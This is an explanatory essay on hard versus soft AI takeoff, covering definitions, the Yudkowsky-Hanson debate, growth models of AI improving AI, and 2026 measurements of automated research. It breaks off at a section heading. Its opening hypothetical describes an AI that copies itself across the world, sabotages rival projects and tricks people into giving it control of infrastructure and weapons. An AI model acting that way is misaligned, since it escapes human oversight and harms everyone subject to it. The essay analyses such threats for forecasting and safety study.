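# Hard and soft AI takeoff: whether one AI would come to dominate, and what would become of humans, their information and their values

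## The two scenarios and the terms they use

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff this takes minutes to months, too little time for the rest of the world to adapt. In a soft takeoff it takes years or decades, and society changes along with the machines. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on a forum that has hosted much of the debate, draws the same boundary. People care about the difference mainly because it might affect whether one AI controls everything or the world stays divided among many powers.

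In outline, the hard scenario begins when a company trains a system that can do AI research as well as the company's own staff. The system works on its own design, and each version is better at this than the last. Within weeks it outthinks every other machine and every human institution. It copies itself onto computers around the world, sabotages rival AI projects, and tricks people into giving it access to power plants, factories and weapons. Nobody has had time to build a comparable machine to use against it. It then builds automated factories on Earth and sends machines to the Moon and the asteroids, until it can use the matter and sunlight of the whole solar system.

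In the soft scenario, no single month matters much. Several companies and governments keep releasing better AI, and useful systems go on sale long before they match humans at every task. Brian Tomasik, in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), expects such partial systems to upend society many times before human-level AI exists. When a program goes rogue, the people fighting it have AI tools nearly as good. Over twenty or thirty years, machines take on most work and then most decisions, because events move too fast for humans to follow. But at every point several firms, states and AI systems have comparable strength and must bargain with one another, and resources such as asteroid mines have different owners.

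### Measuring the speed

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long a machine takes to get from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of about a dozen rival usages, lists his three bands as fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). The bands reflect how much people could do in response. Over decades, governments can react and developers can test each system before they build a stronger one, but a weekend is too short for either. Bostrom's moderate band includes both hard and soft takeoffs, since a takeoff of four months is hard and one of four years is soft.

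In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) looks at the world economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The research group AI Impacts generalizes the test: in a slow takeoff, a doubling in n years has to follow a completed doubling in 4n years or less. An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition includes growth that would be extraordinary today.

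A toy calculation in the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* helps locate the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. It assumes that total output is the sum of human output, fixed at 1, and AI output, which triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output was 1/81 and the total about 1.01, so the total very nearly doubled over those four years. A little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 0.5 and the total is 1.5. The total grew by about half in the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The threshold in this model is roughly a tripling per year. The commenter who worked through the tripling case,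 apparently Christiano, had earlier put the probability of a fast takeoff by this test at 30 percent and had since raised it to 40 or 50 percent.

Bostrom's measure, which is based on time, and Christiano's, which is based on economic output, can classify the same events differently. If an AI became superintelligent on Monday and seized power by Friday, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure, even though world output might not have changed. If output then never doubled within a year, the takeoff would be neither slow nor fast by Christiano's measure.

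Measuring a takeoff by time is difficult because there may be no single moment when AI becomes "human-level". Tobias Baumann expects AI to pass humans in some domains well before others, and would rather track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises. AI Impacts concedes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

Christiano's label has also caused confusion. A slow takeoff in his sense brings more change sooner, because weaker AI is already transforming the world. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that people have wasted years arguing past each other over this, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Smoothness is arguably a separate property, though. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats continuity as a measure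 of surprise, so a very fast rise can be continuous if it follows a predictable curve, and a slow one can still contain jumps.

### Power and goals

A dominant AI is a single AI, or a set of copies acting as one, that no other power can overrule. Singleton is a broader term for a world with one top decision-maker of any kind, such as a dominant AI or a world government. In a many-AI world, which the literature usually calls multipolar, several AI systems, or the groups using them, hold comparable power.

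Bostrom calls a lead large enough to produce a singleton a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group through his chapter on it, and one participant gave the definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This participant's example was the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. He thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and replenishing its stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another participant doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Tomasik points out that the United States did not try in any case, so an actor with such an advantage may not use it.

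A singleton could also rule lightly. Sebastian Hagen, another member of Grace's group, described one that would prevent existential catastrophes and otherwise let human development continue as normal.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. It need not be dominant or hostile to anyone. A dominant AI could be perfectly aligned with its developers, in which case everyone else would be subject to the developers' wishes.

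### Speed and the number of winners

Many definitions combine how fast AI advances with how many systems or groups are involved. Tomasik defines a hard takeoff as the rise of "a single computer or set of computers", and Christiano contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. CeSIA separates speed from number, with good reason, since well-known authors have argued for each combination of the two.

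| | One power ends up on top | Several powers stay comparable |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Yudkowsky: a single AI quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it | Hanson: world output doubles within months, with no project far ahead of the rest |
| **Slow** | Tomasik: many comparable AIs for a while, then a singleton | Christiano: years of accelerating growth, with no sudden lead for anyone |

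The economist Robin Hanson is hard to classify. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. In his scenario, growth is fast once machine intelligence is in the economy, and he belongs in the top row only if the classification is based on that growth.

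The two slow cells might describe the same world at different times. Tomasik also expects a balance of power among many systems "at least for a while", and a singleton only in the long run, because he thinks competition is unstable and a singleton is stable. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose *Comprehensive AI Services* is another standard reference, belongs in the right-hand column but has no obvious row, because his view concerns the number and kind of systems more than the pace of change. He expects AI to be modular, with separate systems that each do their own task better than one all-purpose system could.

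Takeoff speed is still correlated with the number of winners. CeSIA's chapter gives the usual reason, which is that the first system to make rapid progress in a fast takeoff could outpace the others before they catch up. In Grace's reading group, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. For slower changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Tomasik, however, thinks that even without explosive growth in ability, an AI of only human intelligence might take control of human infrastructure, and hence of the world, if it could distribute copies of itself over the Internet. If he is right, a soft takeoff could also produce a single winner.

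### Humans, information and values

Living humans, human information and human values might each survive a takeoff or not. Human information means the records people have made, data about people, and information that exists only in living bodies and brains. Human values count as surviving only if they still shape what the powers in charge do, so a written record of them is not enough.

Humans could survive even if their information and values did not. For example, a dominant AI might wipe every library and server, then keep ten thousand people in a sealed reserve for an experiment and raise the children with no account of the past. These people's values would have no effect outside the reserve, though some human information would survive in their genomes and memories.

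Human information could also outlast humanity. An AI might store every book, database and genome sequence because the data help it predict how other civilisations might behave, but let humanity die out while it pursues a goal no human would share. It could know human ethics better than any philosopher and never act on it. Tomasik describes a similar rogue AI in control of Earth, which achieves a great deal in science and engineering but does not necessarily respect human values, including the value of preventing suffering in weaker creatures.

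One odd possibility is that human values survive without humans or their records. Suppose engineers succeed in building AIs that care about sparing sentient creatures pain, and a pandemic later kills every human. Over a very long time, the AIs delete the old archives to free up storage. Their successors still work to prevent suffering, though they have no record of who first wanted that.

### How the dispute developed

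The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the core idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), his study of that feedback loop. In that passage, Good did not say how long the explosion would take or whether the first such machine would keep its lead over later ones.

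Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated these points in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also records a live debate at Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a 2013 e-book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues that collects the whole exchange. "Foom" was the debaters' slang for a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky held that one AI could soon become too powerful for the world to control, probably by improving itself. Hanson held that no project, or small set of projects, would get that far ahead of everyone else. He expected whole brain emulation, the running of human brains as software, to transform the economy. One of his chapters in the e-book is titled "Emulations Go Foom", which suggests that he did not object to speed as such.

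Bostrom's view in 2014 was closer to Yudkowsky's. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and a slow one possible, but he did not treat a single winner as settled. The schedule of the *Superintelligence reading group* has separate weeks for multipolar scenarios and for a singleton that forms only after the transition.

Tomasik wrote most of the opening part of his essay in May of the same year, before Bostrom's book appeared. He had long leaned toward Yudkowsky's view, until a friend objected that computing power severely limits human-level minds. He came to think a soft takeoff was more likely, without ruling out a hard one, and later added a point-by-point reply to Bostrom.

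Christiano then became the main defender of the gradual view. He argues that before anyone builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that will already transform the world.

Attempts to clarify the terms have not ended the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the speed of capability gain among the main points that divide forecasters. Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and humans directed and checked it. The review attributes part of the wider disagreement about AI timelines and risk to differing definitions, but it also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

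## How fast AI could improve AI

The speed of Good's intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop inside AI research. Imagine a company that uses a fixed stock of computer chips to run AI systems that work as researchers. They propose changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. Suppose they find a method that gets the same ability from half the computation. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or train more capable ones, and this stronger staff looks for the next improvement. But people and machines alike tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one is probably harder. Progress accelerates if the research staff grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down otherwise.

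The loop can be one program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts a research operation made up of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers, provided that each cycle of improvements adds to the capacity for the next. By that standard, AI doing a larger share of research is not enough to show that a loop exists. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) asks whether a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and whether such gains continue through a sequence of successors. Progress can also speed up in calendar time even if every step takes more work, as long as enough researchers work in parallel and share their results.

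AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term in quite different ways. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to fully autonomous improvement or to growth faster than exponential. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even with no growth in the number of human researchers or chips.

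In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). While humans do the work, effort changes slowly. Once the system does most of the work, effort rises with the system's ability. If difficulty then stays constant, growth is exponential, but if difficulty rises in proportion to ability, the system gains a fixed amount each year. People can use this formula to identify where they disagree, but not to settle the disagreement, because nobody has a unit for either effort or difficulty.

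### A growth model with fixed hardware

Economists have a version with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 as a model of innovation in general, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies it to software:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

A is the ability of AI software, for example the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation provides. The left side is its growth rate. E is research effort, and λ measures how much added effort speeds up progress. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, while with a lower λ they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces.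 θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to ability, so E = cA. Substituting this, and folding the constant c into θ, gives:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles in ability when research input doubles once.

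If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes about three and a half months and the tenth takes five weeks. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 23 months. The doubling times add up to a finite total, 4/(1 − 0.87), so ability in the model becomes infinite after about 31 months.

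With λ = 0.7 instead, software never stops improving, but each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The tenth takes 26 months, and the thousandfold gain takes ten years.

The infinity in the first case is an artefact of the equation. In the model, the hundredth doubling of AI software's ability takes under 12 seconds, while training a new system today takes months. By then, the original chips would be doing about 10^30 times as much useful work as at the start. A chip performs a limited number of operations each second, and any task needs at least a few of them, so r has to fall below 1 at some point. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level routine that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, which researchers can double only once.

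The model describes the period before such limits bind, and nobody knows how long that period is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, assumes roughly another thousandfold gain in training efficiency, which is ten doublings. The runaway case would get through those in just under two years, which is fast but not quite a hard takeoff. Doublings 21 to 30 would be far more abrupt, taking about six weeks in total, but physical limits may well rule them out.

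The individual values of λ and β and the length of the first doubling matter nearly as much as r. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is still 1.2, but the runaway comes after 60 months. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate at which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. A first doubling of 4 months therefore assumes that AI researchers have already nearly doubled that pace.

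### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires data on research input and output over the same years, and such data are rare. Epoch AI estimated r for several areas of software and compared the results with those for the whole economy.

| Area | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Gain in playing strength, converted into computing time | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83, standard error 0.15 |
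| Computer vision | Efficiency of training | Number of authors | Median above 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed to learn | Number of authors | Median above 1 |
| Logic solvers and linear programming | Efficiency of solving problems | Number of authors | Medians above 1 |
| US economy | Overall productivity | Research effort | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The chess estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each update improves its strength and how many tests they ran to get it. Even so, its standard error of 0.15 gives a 95 percent range of about 0.54 to 1.12, which includes both progress that slows down and progress that keeps accelerating. The estimates for the other software areas each rest on a single data point, an average rate of progress over several years. None of the results is statistically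 distinguishable from 1. Two of the measures also don't fit the model, in which the feedback loop depends on running more AI researchers on the same chips. A system that learns from fewer examples doesn't necessarily need less computing power to run.

Still, all the software estimates are far above the figure for the economy as a whole. If r for AI research were close to 0.3, automation would give a one-time boost and then a long slowdown.

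The evidence on language models is not much better. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put substantial probability on r being above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but they think the data are weak and the statistical models misspecified. Cunningham and colleagues use a shortcut. If progress has been steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that both efficiency and inputs triple each year, which makes r exactly 1, the threshold. But they also list other published rates of algorithmic progress, from a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier to a factor of 10. Putting those into the same formula gives an r between 0.8 and 2.1.

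Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) bases a takeoff forecast on a model of this kind. One commenter worried that readers would take the paper's formal presentation as evidence for the forecast. With a range that wide, the worry seems fair. The equation is sound within its limits, but we don't yet have the evidence to determine which side of the threshold AI research is on.

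### Whether chips and experiments are bottlenecks

These estimates may all credit research effort with some progress that came from growing computing power, since researchers had more of it nearly every year in the periods studied. That part of the progress would disappear if AI were improving itself on fixed hardware. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets people try more complex ideas. It therefore does not regard its own results as strong evidence that software alone could produce runaway progress.

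AI research uses a great deal of computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to the final training of models, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

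One slow component can limit how much a whole process improves. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. A thousandfold improvement cuts that stage to 0.05 units, but the total falls only from 100 to 50.05, so the whole process becomes about twice as efficient. Further work on the improved stage can save at most another 0.05 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the neglected part.

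A related problem is that some discoveries might help only with more computation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones, at about 2.5 times a year against 1.5. In the most extreme version, ability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation available for training. With T fixed, better algorithms add nothing once A reaches T. But history might not be a good guide, because companies expected to have more chips every year and so had reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different methods and found them.

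In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) accept that training a system from scratch takes months and that experiments are expensive. They think there may be ways around both problems, so runaway improvement could still happen. For example, researchers could improve an existing system without retraining it, or test ideas on small models first. Gundlach's result counts against testing on small models, which would miss some of the gains that appear only at scale.

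The key question is how far more thinking can replace more experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and computation, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of research labour and computation and compare their progress. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

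Even with enough chips, a larger staff might not speed up research in proportion to its size. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading US developer's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems, and that the shift to tens of thousands and beyond will come within a year or two. But some research steps have to wait for the results of others, which means a low λ in the growth model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a runaway even after AI does all the research.

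Computing power need not stay fixed. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software loop as only the classic case of an intelligence explosion. AI could also help to design better chips and build more of them, and AI companies can spend their growing revenue on both. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the software loop because they depend on investment and construction. The world's stock of AI computing power already grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, but local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. If chips are the main constraint, AI would improve at the pace of construction and manufacturing, which points to a soft takeoff.

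### The time it takes to test an idea

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues more generally that the need for experiments limits takeoff speed. Superior intelligence might produce hypotheses faster, he argues, but choosing between them would still require experiments. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity without the mathematics and measurements of the next two thousand years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and did not detect it until 2012.

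Luuk turns this into a simple model. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, and a share p of them would lead to progress. The researcher picks the best one with probability s, which stands for intelligence, and otherwise picks at random and succeeds with probability p. The chance of a productive choice is therefore s + (1 − s)p. Every test takes the same time, no matter who chose it.

If half of all ideas are good, a perfect chooser (s = 1) is only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary researcher (s = 0.1), because the ordinary researcher often succeeds by luck. If one idea in ten is good, the perfect chooser is 5.3 times as fast. As good ideas become very rare, this advantage approaches but never exceeds a factor of 10, the ratio of the two values of s.

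Luuk also ran simulations in which agents searched for improvements among 100 possible discoveries, some of which depended on others. He repeated each setting 100 times. A superintelligent agent with s = 0.9 finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary researcher, within the ceiling of 9. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

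He concludes that believers in a fast takeoff face a dilemma. Intelligence gives a large advantage only where most ideas fail, and in the physical world those are the cases that need slow experiments. Requiring approval for some steps had a similar effect in the simulations. In the digital setting, it cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary researcher from 8.6 to 2.8, because the agent had previously wasted so little time that the delays made up most of its total time.

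The argument is right that intelligence cannot make a cell culture grow faster. But the numerical ceiling follows from values that Luuk chose, so it is much less informative than it looks. Nobody has measured s for human researchers. If an ordinary researcher on a very hard problem had an s of 0.001, the same formula would put the ceiling at 1,000. Luuk also ran comparisons with weaker baselines, and in one the advantage reached 82. Even a ninefold speed-up would fit ten years of research into 13 months.

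The model also leaves out one of the main uses of intelligence, which is designing better tests. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals causes a reaction. Someone who tests them one at a time needs about 500 tests on average, but someone who mixes half of them together, checks for the reaction, and keeps halving the group needs only ten. Luuk's model would treat both people as running the same kind of test. He acknowledges that the simulations omit reusing earlier results and creating knowledge by reasoning alone.

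Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where experiments run at computer speed and many can run at once. This covers a large part of AI research. A test of a small code change might take minutes, while a test of a new training method at full scale takes months. For the software loop, his argument therefore reduces to the dispute over experiments and chips. His argument is stronger at a later stage, when a highly capable AI tries to develop new medicines, weapons or machines. Forethought likewise expects faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics.

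### Measurements from 2026

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. But AI companies hold nearly all the relevant data, and competition discourages them from sharing it. Most of the figures below come from the companies themselves.

The most recent figures come from OpenAI. In September, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart of how much a typical OpenAI researcher spends on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. Spending rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI had also reported that the share of its research computation used for internal coding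 work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures suggest that researchers find the agents valuable, but they measure what goes into research, and a company could spend a hundred times as much on agents and discover things only slightly faster.

METR tested output more directly in July, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models the already highly optimised code and up to $10,000 each for computation, but they made only small contributions.

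That result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot is useful for the low-hanging fruit, but picking all of it does not bring the higher fruit within reach. The contest might understate what agents can do, because dozens of people had already taken the easy gains. But the easy gains have often been taken in mature research fields too.

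Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, gives some of the most striking figures, all self-reported. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more research progress. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. This result is the most interesting, since many people expect AI to lack judgement about which experiments to run.

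METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic estimates that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. A constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would make each doubling faster than the last. Such an acceleration is becoming hard to detect, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

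Estimates of how much faster researchers work with AI vary widely, and nearly all come from asking people. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May METR survey in which technical workers reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI as without it, and an April survey in which Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4. People are not very good at judging this. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools actually slowed experienced programmers down.

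### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these numbers into a test. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models with scores on different benchmarks on a single scale. The loop sustains itself if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research, which they set at 1;
- the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more index point of AI ability;
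- the number of points that better software adds, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

To pass the test, each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent, because one divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

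To see how far reality is from this, the economists look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave little or no speed-up at the start of this period and a fourfold one at the end, the figure from Anthropic's staff. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent a point, whereas 15 percent a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was only twofold, each point added just over 4 percent.

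The loop therefore did not sustain itself over this period, but small changes in the inputs can reverse that conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is one of the estimates in the economists' paper, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 percent a point, below the average gain of 9 percent. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added 19 percent. The economists think the effect per point has been increasing.

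Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An acceleration might also remain narrow, with AI rapidly improving at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code, but not at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy. The loop would then sustain itself by their test without being a takeoff in the full sense.

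### Forecasts of takeoff length

The fastest forecasts in the literature are old. In 2008, Yudkowsky, as quoted by Luuk, expected self-improvement to reach superintelligence in "weeks or less" once it passed a critical point. The 2026 measurements show no process that fast, but they could not detect one that has not yet started.

Many recent forecasts are about when a takeoff might begin. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic expects that by 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks, if the current trend continues. Either forecast could come true and the takeoff could still be slow, if r is below 1 or chips are scarce. Clark and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in people believing that their technology will soon be extremely powerful, which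 is a reason for some caution but does not make them wrong.

In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated how likely it was that effective computation would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective computation counts both more chips and better software. At that speed, three years of progress at the old rate would take one year. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. They answered before the 2026 evidence appeared, so they might give higher numbers now.

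Forethought argued in March 2025 that advanced AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At the time, the number of AI systems that developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because each system was becoming ten times cheaper to run and the supply of chips to run them was growing 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI research effort ever matched human effort and kept growing 25-fold a year, the two combined would be 13 times as large a year later. How much faster technology would then advance depends on the same bottlenecks as before. This would be a soft takeoff, but governments would have to deal with roughly ten years of new technology every year.

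In the most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Taken literally, these dates imply a very slow transition, lasting 69 years. But the wording of a question can shift answers to this survey by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, and it seems odd to expect employers to keep humans in some jobs for seven decades after machines could do all of them better. Law, regulation and a preference for human workers might explain part of the gap, but much of it probably reflects how hard it is to give consistent answers about events so unlike anything that has happened before.

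Better data on today's systems might not bring the forecasters much closer together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from a long-running series of podcast interviews, and compared thousands of pairs of opposing conclusions about existential risk. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun expects gradual development, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

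## Whether one AI would pull ahead of the rest

A lead of a few months could matter very little or a great deal, depending on how fast AI is improving at the time. Suppose two companies follow the same path, and the second reaches every point on it L years after the first. If ability grows by a factor of G each year, the leader's AI is always G^L times as capable as its rival's. With a lag of four months (L = 1/3), it is about 2.2 times as capable when G is 10, 10 times as capable when G is 1,000, and 100 times as capable when G is 1,000,000.

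Current growth is near the bottom of that range. Algorithms and computing power each improve roughly threefold a year, so effective computation grows about tenfold. If both companies buy chips at the same pace, the one that is four months behind has a little less than half as much effective computation as the leader. Effective computation would double every five weeks if G were 1,000, and every 18 days if G were a million.

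When growth speeds up or slows down, the gap between the leader and a rival depends on how much the leader gained over the most recent period as long as the rival's lag. Suppose a feedback loop has returns to research of 1.2 and its first doubling takes four months. A rival that begins four months late starts one doubling behind. By the time the leader completes its tenth doubling, the rival has completed only seven, so the gap has grown from twofold to eightfold while the lag is still four months. If the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and by the tenth the leader is only about 11 percent ahead.

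The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote a similar example from Bostrom. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the project has a superintelligence three months before the rival's system starts doing most of the work of improving itself.

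### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the two companies never affect each other, but a follower can copy the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe two ways in *Against racing to AGI*. A rival can buy ordinary access to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, which researchers call distillation. Or it can steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system. On a five-level scale of security, where only the top level keeps out a determined and well-funded state, AI companies generally rank at level 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. A successful theft would immediately cut the lag to almost nothing, although the thief would still need the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it.

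Rivals can also slow the leader by sabotaging its data centres. Spending could widen or narrow the lead. A leader with the best product earns more and can buy more chips, but a government that feels threatened might outspend any company.

Extra ability may also have diminishing returns in war. An AI that designs drones ten times as fast doesn't give its owner ten times as many drones, because factories still have to build them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

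Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag between the leading group and the runner-up to shrink as more groups try to build advanced AI. They expect it to grow if progress comes in unpredictable jumps, because the second group might need a long time to find whatever the first one found.

### The case for spread-out progress

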